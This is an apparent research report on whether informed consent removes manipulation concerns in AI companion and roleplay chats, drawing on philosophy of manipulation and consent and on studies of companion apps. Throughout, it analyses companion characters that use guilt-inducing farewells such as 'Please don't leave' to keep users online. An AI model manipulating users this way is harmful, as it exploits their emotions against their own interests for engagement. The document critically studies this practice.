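# Does Informed Consent Remove the Manipulation Concern in AI Companion and Roleplay Chats?

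## AI companions, roleplay and the argument from consent

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Roleplay is a conversation in which the user and the AI speak as characters in an invented situation, such as a detective and a suspect, or two lovers in a story the user made up. The two overlap considerably. Many companion apps are in effect libraries of characters, and a user may spend months in one romance without deciding whether it is a story or a relationship.

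Users of these products generally know that they are talking to software, and many come for the emotional effect. On one view, this separates the chats from ordinary manipulation, such as a salesman's false friendliness, where the target has agreed to nothing. On another view, an influence can be manipulative even when a person expects it and agrees to it. Developers writing rules for their characters and legislators writing laws on manipulative AI both have to decide how much a user's agreement matters.

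### What the apps offer

Researchers define AI companions differently. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) limits the term to products that companies design for friendship, romance or general wellbeing, and excludes general assistants such as ChatGPT, whose makers have different financial incentives. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The broader definition suits a discussion of consent because people can also grow attached to general assistants, but the narrower one is useful for examining why a company might want a chat to continue.

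According to Muldoon and Parke, dedicated companion chatbots all express empathy, have human traits such as a name and a backstory, and adapt to the user, often by using memory to build up a profile over time. Following the philosopher Henry Shevlin, they also sort companions by where the personality comes from: some imitate a real person, some have a fixed character, and some leave the traits to the user. A user who has written a character's temper has asked for that temper in a way that the user of a ready-made character has not.

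Companies' marketing shows the range of AI companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular apps. Replika presents itself as "The AI companion who cares" and gives each user a single, steady partner. Character.AI advertises "Millions of user-created Characters and voices". A public benefit corporation runs Flourish and markets it as a "24/7 Wellness Buddy".

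A chat begins when the user picks or creates a character and types a message. The app sends that message to a large language model (software that generates text), along with a description of the character, the recent conversation and whatever the app has stored about the user. The model then generates the character's next line. The user can reply in character, narrate an action, change the setting, or drop the story and talk about a bad day at work, all in the same window. Some apps add voice calls, animated avatars and pictures of the companion.

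A human friend eventually gets tired or has to leave, whereas a chatbot can reply for as long as someone writes to it. Knox and colleagues list this lack of natural endpoints among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions. The user has to end the chat. Some users close the app, while others say goodbye first, as they would to a person, which gives the character a chance to answer.

### How the apps earn money

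Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas and colleagues point out that all of these bring in more when users stay longer and keep coming back. At the time of their study, three of the six apps carried ads and five sold premium extras. Muldoon and Parke call the business "friendship-as-a-service" and see a conflict of interest in it, because the user wants to be less lonely while the company earns most from a user who still needs the app. They grant that the two interests coincide up to a point, since people pay for what they value. The conflict begins where deeper attachment raises revenue at the expense of the user's wellbeing.

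Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports figures from its chief executive's sworn declaration. In August 2026 the app took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, which it had introduced only in mid-2025. With about 12 million monthly users, that was about 44 cents per user for the month. The company was running an operating loss of $8–9 million a month, and computing made up 45% of its costs. Lawsuits added to its financial problems, but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without them.

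These numbers are a reason to doubt that every extra minute of conversation is profitable. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that computing costs rise with every conversation. A subscriber on a flat fee who chats for twice as long therefore costs more to serve and brings in no more revenue that month. The company gains if the user sees more ads or becomes attached enough to renew. This gives it a less direct reason to keep someone online at midnight than a per-minute charge would, though an app that sells advertising still has a reason to do so.

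### How many people use them

Estimates of AI companion use in 2026 range from a few per cent of adults to more than a quarter, mostly because the surveys worded their questions differently. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February. Four per cent said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Three per cent used Character.AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of American adult internet users as AI companion users. It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement.

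The two surveys' results are closer than they look. Among the 27%, a fifth had turned to a chatbot when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. About 2% of adult internet users had used one for romantic chat, and between 4% and 5% for roleplay, although the roleplay question concerned "various scenarios I might face", which could mean rehearsing a job interview as well as fiction. A reasonable reading is that around one in twenty American adults uses AI for company in the ordinary sense, and that a much larger group uses it in ways that come close to that.

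Younger people report more use of AI companions. In a Gallup survey of over 16,000 young people worldwide, 33% said they had an AI companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University, found that 13% of young Americans who were dating, engaged or married often took part in romantic or sexual roleplay with an AI companion. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) covers children aged 9 to 12, but its headline figure includes all chatbots, including homework helpers, so it does not show how many children use companions.

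Time spent varies as widely. Character.AI's declaration gives an average of about 120 minutes a day for active users. Rijo cautions that the document does not date this average and that the company had begun barring under-18s from open-ended chats in October 2025, so the current figure may differ. Even so, the heaviest users spend more time with a character than most adults spend with their friends.

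### Informed consent

Informed consent comes from medicine and research on human subjects, where doctors and scientists need a person's permission before treating or studying them. Informed consent is the agreement of a competent person who understands what they are agreeing to, chooses freely and can withdraw. Each of these five elements has a counterpart in a companion app.

The first element is disclosure, which means that whoever asks for consent must supply the relevant facts. For an app, these might include that the user is talking to an AI, and perhaps what the company has set the AI up to do. Understanding is a separate element, because a user who scrolls past the terms of service has been given the facts without taking them in. Competence is the ability to weigh the decision, which young children lack and adults may lose temporarily, for instance in a severe mental health crisis.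 Free choice requires that nobody has forced or unduly pressured the person into agreeing. Finally, the person must be able to withdraw. A cancel button allows this on paper, but whether the user can withdraw in practice depends on what they would lose by pressing it.

### The argument and its two conclusions

With these elements in place, the argument from consent has five premises:

1. Manipulation is wrong because its target does not know of it or has not accepted it.
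2. Users of AI companions know what influence they will be under.
3. They agree to that influence freely and can stop.
4. They are competent to agree.
5. Agreement of this kind removes the wrong.

It follows, on this argument, that a companion or roleplay chat does not wrongfully manipulate a user who enters it knowingly and freely.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are largely factual, and together they cover the five elements of informed consent. They may be true for one user but not another, or true in a user's first week but not a year later. Premises 1 and 5 are moral claims, so evidence about users cannot establish them. If either is false, the argument fails even for a perfectly informed adult.

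The argument requires that the two faults named in premise 1, ignorance and lack of acceptance, are the only things that make manipulation wrong. If manipulation is also wrong because it exploits a weakness or leaves people worse off, a user could know everything and agree to everything and still have a complaint. Premise 5 would then be false for that user.

The "or" in premise 1 is also a problem, because knowing about an influence is different from accepting it, and a defender of the argument needs both. Shoppers know why a supermarket puts sweets beside the till, but few of them have agreed to it. Acceptance also has to cover the influence that actually follows. This is a question about the scope of consent, meaning the set of acts that an agreement permits. A patient who agrees to an operation on the left knee has not agreed to one on the right, even if the surgeon and the technique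 are the same.

The argument from consent can support two different conclusions. One is that the chat is not manipulation at all, and the other is that it is manipulation but not wrongful. The first treats manipulation like theft. If an owner tells a neighbour to take the bicycle, there is no theft, because lack of permission is part of what theft is. Anyone who draws this conclusion needs a definition of manipulation that excludes consensual influence. The second treats manipulation like a punch in a boxing match, which is still a punch but is not an assault, because the opponent agreed to the bout. This conclusion does not require changing the definition of manipulation, but its defenders must show that people have the power to permit this kind of treatment.

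The choice between these two conclusions affects how rules work. Under the first, a ban on manipulative chatbots does not cover consensual chats, so it needs no exception for them. Under the second, the ban covers those chats unless it includes an exception for consent, and a company relying on that exception might well have to show that the user consented.

### Ana's three cases

Ana is an adult who knows the app on her phone is an AI. She reads the same line from a character on three occasions: "Don't go, I'll be so lonely."

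In case A, Ana has designed a scene with a jealous lover. Her character picks up a coat and heads for the door, and the lover says the line. Ana herself is not leaving the chat. She wrote the quarrel because she wanted to play it, and she will type her character's next move.

In case B, Ana really is leaving the chat. She had asked the app for a jealous character and has enjoyed talking to him for some weeks. Tonight she writes that she is tired and says goodnight, and he says the line. She asked for the jealousy, but now it would keep Ana herself from going, and she has work in the morning.

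In case C, she talks to a default character with settings the company chose, and she has not asked for anything like this line. When she says goodnight, the character says it because the company has found that such lines keep people online.

Each case has counterparts in real products. De Freitas and colleagues give "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" as an example of what a companion might reply to a user who is signing off. *The Ethics of Artificial Intimacy*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), describes a "girlfriend" character in xAI's Grok app, which the company apparently programmed to act "insanely jealous". A user who picks that character from a menu after reading its description falls somewhere between cases B and C. Many other users may fall there too, since only 16% of companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey had customised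 their chatbot's personality, and 28% had given it instructions on how to treat them.

Ana knows the app is an AI in all three cases, but the line can still affect her. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who begins "I know this is an AI, a program" and then worries about how the companion would manage alone if the conversations stopped. The cases differ in whether the departure is fictional, whether Ana asked for jealousy, and why the line appears.

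That last fact is the hardest to establish outside a thought experiment. We know the company's motive in case C only because it is stipulated. In a real app, a clinging farewell might come from the company optimising the system for engagement or, without anyone planning it, from training data full of clinging lovers. Knox and colleagues list both as possible causes of harmful traits. The two causes can also operate together. A company could tune all its characters to hold on to users, including the jealous one that Ana requested. Case B would then be partly case C, and Ana would be unable to tell.

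## What manipulation is, and whether knowing about it ends it

According to Premise 1 of the argument from consent, manipulation is wrong because its target does not know about it or has not accepted it. Ignorance comes first here because some philosophers hold that an influence stops being manipulation once its target can see it. If they are right, Ana's knowledge might mean that she is not being manipulated, whatever she agreed to.

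Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation differs from both rational persuasion, which offers people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative, but they disagree on how to define it. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Premise 1 answers the second question, but any answer to it depends on the answer to the first.

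The entry opens with ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including making someone feel guilty, nagging, and threatening to sulk or withdraw one's friendship. "Don't go, I'll be so lonely" is close to the first of these and slightly resembles the last. Philosophers still dispute what such tactics have in common. Noggle and Shlomo Cohen both published books on manipulation in 2025, and the *Journal of Practical Ethics* planned two special issues around their disagreement. Guest editors De Marco and Davies announce the issues in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*.

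### Influence the target cannot see

The account of manipulation most favourable to the argument from consent treats it as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the people it targets are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

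One of their examples is a psychiatrist's advertisement. A banner on a health website, shown to people looking for a doctor, is harmless. It becomes manipulative if the advertiser shows it only to people it suspects of being depressed, at the hours when it expects them to feel worst. The reader sees the same banner either way and cannot notice the timing. The example also shows why the account is attractive. People who discover that they were targeted this way feel played, whereas persuasion and coercion both happen openly.

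On this account, the right kind of knowledge does end manipulation. Susser and colleagues argue that people who know of an influence can allow for it when they decide, as one consideration among others. But they write that telling people they are targets is not enough to neutralise the effect. The target would also have to understand who the manipulator is, what strategy the manipulator is using, and why. Ana knows that she is talking to an AI, but in case C, where the company has chosen the line because it keeps people online, she cannot learn the strategy or the motive from that. So even on the account most favourable to it, the argument from consent works only if the user knows a good deal more than that the character is software.

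Susser and colleagues note that once people are used to a technology, they stop noticing it and attend to whatever it brings them. After some weeks, Ana may attend to her jealous lover and hardly at all to the app. This probably doesn't make the influence covert by their definition, since she could remind herself of the app in a second. But a fact she knows may still play no part in her decision at midnight.

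### Guilt trips in plain view

The standard counterexample to the idea that knowing about manipulation ends it is the open guilt trip. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money. All weekend he tells her that she is going to a dangerous country and that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may be "lucidly aware" of what Mike is doing and how. Barnhill still calls it manipulation, and most people probably would too.

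Nagging raises the same problem. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month hides neither the method nor the aim. In both examples, the openness is part of how the tactic works. Janice has to notice that her parents are upset, and a parent who didn't notice the nagging would not buy the phone.

Susser and colleagues anticipate the objection. They suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to tempt or guilt the target covertly and failed to hide it. They say that someone who does this often is a manipulative person, but has strictly speaking manipulated someone only when the target was unaware. This explanation fits a clumsy salesman quite well, but not the teenager, who never tried to hide anything, and it need not fit Mike.

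Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds the example of Zaire, an online marketer and expert in targeted advertisements. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The advertisements influence her even though she has the knowledge of who, how and why that the hidden-influence account requires. A defender of that account could reply that the advertisements do not manipulate her if they only make her reconsider. The guilt trip is the stronger case, because Janice acts against a plan she had already made.

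Klenk also argues, without relying on examples, against the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, a target who uncovers the influence stops it from counting as manipulation. Klenk finds this odd because whether someone manipulates should depend on what that person does, and a lucky guess by the target should not change it. He adds that the view suggests people who could have seen through the influence share the blame for it, and that it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. A companion company could also favor education, and answer complaints about clinging characters with a help page explaining the behavior.

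Susser and colleagues can answer part of this criticism. They also write that the attempt to be covert matters most, so they can say that a company whose trick Ana spots has tried to manipulate her and failed. The judgment of the company then doesn't depend on whether she happened to spot the trick, but this answer doesn't help with the cases of Mike or the teenager.

### Hidden intentions

Other philosophers accept that the influence may be visible but say that manipulation requires hiding the intention behind it. Radim Bělohrad, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. The target knows that someone is trying to influence her but is mistaken about the purpose, so she does not think hard about whether to resist. Gregory Whitfield's definition requires only that manipulators use methods that obscure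 their intentions and make those intentions deniable.

Both proposals fit companion apps fairly well. In case C, the line expresses a lover's wish to be with Ana, but the company's actual purpose is to keep her online. In case B, she asked for a jealous character, so she knows why he sounds jealous, and if the app is only doing what she asked, the line has no purpose she hasn't been told about. The hidden-intention view therefore separates B from C, as many people will want to. Whitfield's deniability also fits, because a company accused of holding on to its users can always reply that this is just how the character talks.

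Guilt trips and nagging remain a difficulty. The teenager intends to get the phone, and everyone in the house knows it. Bělohrad has an answer, which Cohen (2023) examines at length in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* Bělohrad grants that a target may see through a manipulator, but he says the test is whether the manipulator could state the intention outright and still succeed. Mike could hardly say "I am exaggerating our fear so that you will feel guilty and stay at home."

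Cohen replies that this is the wrong test. To make someone feel guilty, a person has to act the part. Merely announcing a guilt trip leaves out that performance, so the announcement's failure does not show that the performance depends on concealment. In his example, a mother asks her daughter how she can do "this" after all the hardship of raising her, where "this" is a trifling matter that concerns only the daughter. The daughter sees through it at once but reluctantly admits that it works on her. Cohen also points out that some influences work even when fully announced. Patients can improve on pills that their doctor has told them are placebos.

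Bělohrad's fallback is to say that if a target sees the influence and still cannot resist it, perhaps it was coercion. Cohen thinks this would excuse far too many people. Coercion normally removes blame, so an unfaithful husband could clear himself by showing that someone had openly seduced him. Cohen adds that drug companies send attractive sales representatives to doctors who know why they have come. The visits increase prescriptions, but nobody would say that the doctors were coerced. Ana, likewise, can put the phone down whenever she likes, so it would be strange to say that the app forced her to stay for another half hour.

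### Faulty feelings and social pressure

If open guilt trips are manipulation, something other than concealment must make them manipulative. One candidate is trickery in a broad sense. In a 1996 paper that Barnhill quotes and then amends, Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as levers that a manipulator can move away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters in the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to make another person fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. The classic example is Iago, who makes Othello murderously jealous of his innocent wife.

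Barnhill narrows the definition because pushing someone into being too selfish makes them fall short of an ideal but does not look like manipulation. She adds that the shortfall must be of a kind that typically goes against the target's interests, or is likely to in the circumstances. In her second story, Janice has embezzled money, and Mike spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should give it back. Janice feels guilty and returns the money. This is not manipulation, because her guilt is warranted.

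The two stories give a test for Ana's case, which is whether guilt is an appropriate response when she says goodnight and the character answers that he will be lonely. If nobody will be lonely when she closes the app, guilt is not appropriate, but she may know this and still feel guilty, as the worried Replika user did. Knowing the facts protects her from trickery that depends on a false belief, since she cannot both know that the character feels nothing and believe that he will suffer, but it is much less reliable against trickery that works through emotion.

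Not everything people call manipulation involves trickery. A parent nagged for a month may have only true beliefs and be reasonably irritated. To cover such cases, some philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this definition in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In their example, a patient is not convinced that he should take a drug. The doctor makes it clear that refusal will be upsetting, and the patient gives in for the sake of their relationship. Refusing would have been awkward, but not overwhelmingly difficult.

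In this report, manipulative pressure means influence that works by making refusal emotionally or socially difficult, without amounting to coercion. The doctor's displeasure puts this kind of pressure on the patient. Knowing about the pressure does not reduce it, because the displeasure affects the patient only if he is aware of it.

The pressure account is incomplete as a theory of manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most supporters of the account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. It is also unclear how much pressure counts as manipulation. A friend who says "I'll miss you" at the station makes leaving slightly harder but is not manipulating anyone. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that pressure is manipulative only when the person applying it aims at a weakness that they believe will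 leave the target unable to resist. By that standard the friend is not manipulative, but an app that stores what its users have said about themselves and uses it to word a farewell might be.

It is also unclear how serious the consequences of refusing are for Ana. Mike's fear may be exaggerated, but he is a real person and Janice will have to face him. If Ana's character has no feelings, the main consequence of leaving him is her own discomfort. That discomfort still matters, because people put up with a good deal to avoid seeming unkind. It grows if the app stores the goodbye and the character is cold to her the next day.

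### Knowing better and staying anyway

The word "manipulation" covers both trickery and pressure, which is puzzling because they look so different. Noggle (2020) argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that both are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure works only if the target acts akratically, or against their own better judgment, as a dieter does by eating cake. His 2025 book develops this idea into what he calls the Mistake Account.

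On this view, a person can have full knowledge and still be manipulated. Weakness of will even requires some knowledge, because nobody can act against a better judgment they do not have. Ana has work in the morning. In case B, she knows that she should sleep and that the jealous lover is a character she asked for, but she stays in the chat until one o'clock. Reminding her that he is an AI would not correct a mistake, because she already has the facts right.

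The account's weak point is its claim that pressure always works through weakness of will. Noggle notes in his own encyclopedia entry that Cohen disputes this. Barnhill and Cohen both use a story in which two parents are discussing a family camping trip that one of them does not want. The other calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. In Cohen's version, the reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing the children, and so has been manipulated without making a mistake.

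Barnhill classes the camping trip as manipulation of a situation, which she excludes from her definition because it covers only the manipulation of persons. Noggle could do the same, but the distinction may be hard to draw in a companion app. If Ana's character sulks for days whenever she leaves abruptly, staying ten more minutes tonight might be worth it for a pleasant evening tomorrow. She would be making no mistake by staying, and the app would have arranged her options so that staying was the better choice.

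### Influence that does not care about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. On his account, people act manipulatively when they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregard whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. The typical manipulator would have chosen the method even if it showed the target no reasons at all. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, a 2022 chapter by Klenk, compares this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth.

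This test is convenient for apps. Klenk discusses reminders from the meditation app Headspace. A reminder is manipulative if the designers chose it to raise engagement and would have used it whether or not it showed users reasons to meditate, but not if they chose it because it points users to those reasons. What the user knows makes no difference to the test. Case C is then a very clear example of manipulation, since the company picked the line for its effect and would have picked another if that had worked better.

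The obvious objection is that the definition covers too much. Klenk concedes that much ordinary selling would be manipulative, because sellers seldom aim to show buyers their reasons, but he says that "manipulative" need not mean "wrong". That is consistent, but it makes the account less useful for deciding whether a companion app has wronged its users, since a finding of manipulation becomes a reason to look further.

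There may also be no definition that works. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book, remarks that manipulation is everywhere in our lives but still poorly understood. He then treats it as a cluster concept, in which there are clear examples and other cases count to the extent that they resemble them, with no feature that every case must have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features he has in mind. The person exerting the influence intends to work the target like a mechanism and gets into the target's head. The influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities, is not transparent, has effects the target does not want, and departs from what people would expect in the situation. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine holds the cluster together.

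On Cohen's view, knowing about an influence makes it somewhat less manipulative, because the influence becomes more transparent while its other features stay the same. Ana's request in case B reduces the manipulation further, because she now expects jealousy and to some extent wants it. This weakens two more features but removes neither, since she did not want to be tired at work. Cohen's view therefore supports the argument from consent in a way that the pressure and carelessness accounts do not, by explaining how asking for an influence makes it less manipulative.

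The drawback is a loss of firm answers. Cohen counts many harmless kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming a shy guest's nerves by some means other than argument, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, argue that if no single feature is common to all manipulation, there need not be a single reason why it is wrong. This matters for premise 1, because ignorance could then explain why the psychiatrist's advertisement is wrong but play no part in why a guilt trip is wrong.

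### The accounts applied to Ana

The table applies each account to Ana's three cases: the scene she wrote (A), her goodbye to a jealous character she asked for (B), and her goodbye to a default character that uses the company's own line (C).

| Account | Does knowing about it end the manipulation? | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she knows who is influencing her, how and why | No manipulation | None, unless the company has also tuned the character | Manipulation, unless she knows the company's purpose |
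| Trickery | Only where it relies on a false belief | No manipulation | Manipulation, if the line is meant to cause misplaced guilt | Manipulation |
| Pressure | No | No pressure on Ana herself | Manipulation, if leaving becomes hard enough | Manipulation, on the same condition |
| Mistake | No | No manipulation | Manipulation, if the line is meant to keep her against her better judgment | Manipulation, on the same condition |
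| Careless influence | No | Probably none | Depends on why the system produces the line | Manipulation |
| Cluster concept | It weakens one feature of several | Little resemblance | Borderline | Strong resemblance |

Case A is easy on almost every account, because the line doesn't steer any of Ana's own decisions. The answer in the fifth row is tentative because Klenk's definition covers attempts to make people feel things, and so might include a fair amount of fiction.

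Case C is manipulation on every account, provided one or two conditions are met. Ana's knowledge that she is talking to an AI doesn't meet any of them. Case B is manipulation on some accounts but not others. Those who think manipulation must be hidden will say that Ana got what she asked for, while those who think it can consist of pressure will say that she is under pressure, even though she asked for it.

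The part of premise 1 about ignorance therefore looks too narrow. It holds on the hidden-influence account, but that account has most trouble with open guilt trips, and Ana's character attempts something very close to one. We could reserve the word "manipulation" for hidden influence and call Mike's weekend campaign something else, but Janice's complaint against her father would be just as good, and so would Ana's against the app. The argument from consent has to rest on acceptance, which requires knowledge among other things.

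### Influence that nobody intended

Most of these definitions assume a manipulator with intentions. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate why with Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologizes for manipulating a friend and adds, "I didn't mean to; I didn't realize I was manipulating you". The apology sounds odd because people seem to manipulate others on purpose. Some philosophers require only that the manipulator be capable of acting intentionally, while others require a particular intention. For Noggle, writing in 1996, it was the intention to make the target fall short of an ideal.

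Case C meets either requirement without any claim about the AI's mind. People at the company chose the line for its effect and used the chatbot to deliver it, as they might use a letter. Intent is less clear in real apps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests variations of a platform's interface and keeps those that raise engagement. It might select a guilt trip without anyone having thought of using guilt. And if a clinging farewell comes only from the training data, nobody was even trying to retain users.

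One could say that manipulation never requires intention, or that it always does, in which case these systems cannot manipulate. According to the encyclopedia, many readers will probably find both answers unappealing. Under intermediate proposals, these systems manipulate in a looser sense, or their influence is "manipulation-like". These descriptions are reasonable, but they do not settle who, if anyone, has done something wrong.

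Human cases suggest a better approach, because people also manipulate without a clear plan. Baron argues that manipulators need only aim to get their way and be reckless about the means, and that they need not be aware of what they are doing. Kate Manne imagines Joan, who showers inattentive relatives with extravagant gifts that make them feel guilty, though she never consciously meant them to. If the same standard applies to companies, an app is manipulative when its designers did not take enough care to keep it from influencing users in manipulative ways, even if they never set out to manipulate anyone.

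Klenk's account leads to a similar conclusion about the designers. For the chatbot itself, the account turns on whether a machine can aim to show people reasons. Klenk doubted this in 2021 because most machines could not even grasp causes. If he was right, almost any influence a chatbot aimed to have would be manipulative. His argument looks weaker for current language models, which can give reasons for and against staying up late if someone asks. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model chooses its words in order to show people those reasons.

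Looking at the designers' care avoids that problem, because a company leaves evidence of what it did. An investigator could ask what the company trained its characters to maximise, whether it tested how they respond to a goodbye, and what it did when it saw the results. Suppose the clinging line came from the training data and the company then noticed that it lengthened sessions. If the company kept the line for that reason, the line is now there by choice, and the app is close to case C.

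The proposal has a gap, though, because Ana would lose the same hour of sleep if a company tested its characters conscientiously and missed the line. Klenk's 2022 chapter deals with this by asking separately whether a person's behaviour was manipulated. He imagines *Othello* rewritten with Iago as a cyborg. Whatever is wrong with Othello's jealousy seems to be wrong in the new version too, whether or not the cyborg can intend anything. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice to the person explains it, and that a technology can be the source of the injustice.

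This returns the focus to Ana and requires some view of what an app owes her. In case C the injustice is easy to identify, since the company used her kindness for profit. Case B is harder because she asked for a jealous lover and got one. Whether his plea is unjust to her depends on what her request permitted.

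## Whether a person can consent to being manipulated

According to premise 5 of the argument from consent, Ana's agreement removes whatever would otherwise be wrong with her lover's plea. Her request for a jealous character clearly makes some difference, since she would have good reason to resent the same message from a stranger. It is less clear how much an agreement can change.

Consent changes what others may do by waiving a claim against them. Anyone who ignores a person's claim, such as the claim that others stay out of their home, wrongs that person. A homeowner who invites a visitor in waives that claim for the visit, so entering is no longer trespass. Tufts University's *Consent and Consent Theater* quotes a dictionary that defines waiver as "intentionally relinquishing or abandoning a known right, claim, or privilege". The word "known" matters for companion apps because Ana may never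 have considered whether she has a claim against a company that uses her affection to keep her online.

A waiver also has built-in limits. Ana can waive only her own claims, and waiving them does not make a bad result good. If she loses her job because she keeps staying up late, she is still out of work, even though her agreement may mean that she cannot blame anyone.

### Defeated and outweighed wrongs

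An act that is normally wrong can be permissible because the wrong is outweighed or because it is defeated. Suppose someone breaks a promise to have lunch with a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital. The injury outweighs the promise, but the promise still counts, so the driver should apologise to the friend. A surgeon who cuts open a consenting patient has nothing to apologise for. The patient's consent defeats the wrong, so nothing counts against the cut in the first place.

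Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, makes the same distinction between exceptions and exemptions. With an exception, the other person's claim remains in force but something more important overrides it, so that person may still be owed an apology or compensation. With an exemption, the claim is not in force.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that manipulation is presumed wrong, but that this presumption can be defeated or outweighed. Some settings defeat it, and the encyclopedia's examples are plays that work on the audience's emotions and misdirection in games and sports. Elsewhere, a strong enough reason can outweigh it, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work, whereas a playwright doesn't need to look for an honest alternative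 to a sad scene.

The argument from consent works only if Ana's agreement means that the clinging line doesn't wrong her. A company might instead defend the line by pointing out that its app makes people less lonely, but then it has to show that this benefit outweighs the wrong, which is much harder. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) allow researchers to play on people's motives when recruiting them only if the outcome is good enough and no ethically preferable method would achieve it. A companion app could surely comfort people without pleading with them at bedtime, so the clinging line would fail the second condition.

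Case A, where Ana wrote the quarrel herself, is like the plays. In Case C, Ana made no request that could remove the concern about manipulation. Case B is the difficult one, and the answer depends partly on what makes manipulation wrong.

### Which wrongs a person can waive

Sophie Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) is the account most favourable to premise 5. She argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that when it wrongs someone, it does so by infringing some other right of theirs. In a summary on the website Soziopolis, she describes these as rights against interference by other people and calls her position the Reductive View.

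Her evidence is cases in which people make each other reason worse and, in her judgment, wrong nobody. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, to make him take foolish risks. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, to make the ties seem cheap. In another example, Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is not tall, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert agrees that Molly wrongs Tom, but says this is because he has a right not to be misled.

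People can generally waive rights of this kind. But on Gibert's view, Ana would have to waive the particular right that the lover's plea infringes, and it is not obvious which right that is. It might be a right to privacy if the app searched her old confessions for the most effective wording, or the right not to be misled if the plea gave her a false idea of why it appeared. She waives neither right by asking for a jealous character. Parmer objects that Gibert offers no general theory of which rights against interference people have, and without one it is hard to say what Ana would need to agree to.

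Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong because of how manipulators use people's own powers of decision. In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021), he notes that hitting people on the head also stops them from acting on their reasons, but does not manipulate them. Tom Sawyer, by contrast, does manipulate his friends. He pretends to enjoy painting a fence to get them to do it, and they decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting. In later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Renzo writes that the manipulator takes over a person's agency and turns it "against itself". He thinks this is true even of manipulators who mean well, because they still impose an end on the other person.

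Consent can remove this wrong in at least some cases. A runner might ask a friend to shame her out of bed on winter mornings. The taunts work on her pride, but she chose the goal and the method, so the friend imposes nothing on her. Ana in case A is in the same position. In case B she chose the character's jealousy because it made the romance entertaining, but tonight it works against her wish to be awake at her desk in the morning. If the company has also tuned the character to lengthen sessions, it is pursuing a goal she never adopted.

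Some Kantians would go further and say that certain ways of using people are disrespectful even if those people agree to them, as many of us would say about a slavery contract. A plea from a fictional boyfriend seems too minor to count as one of them.

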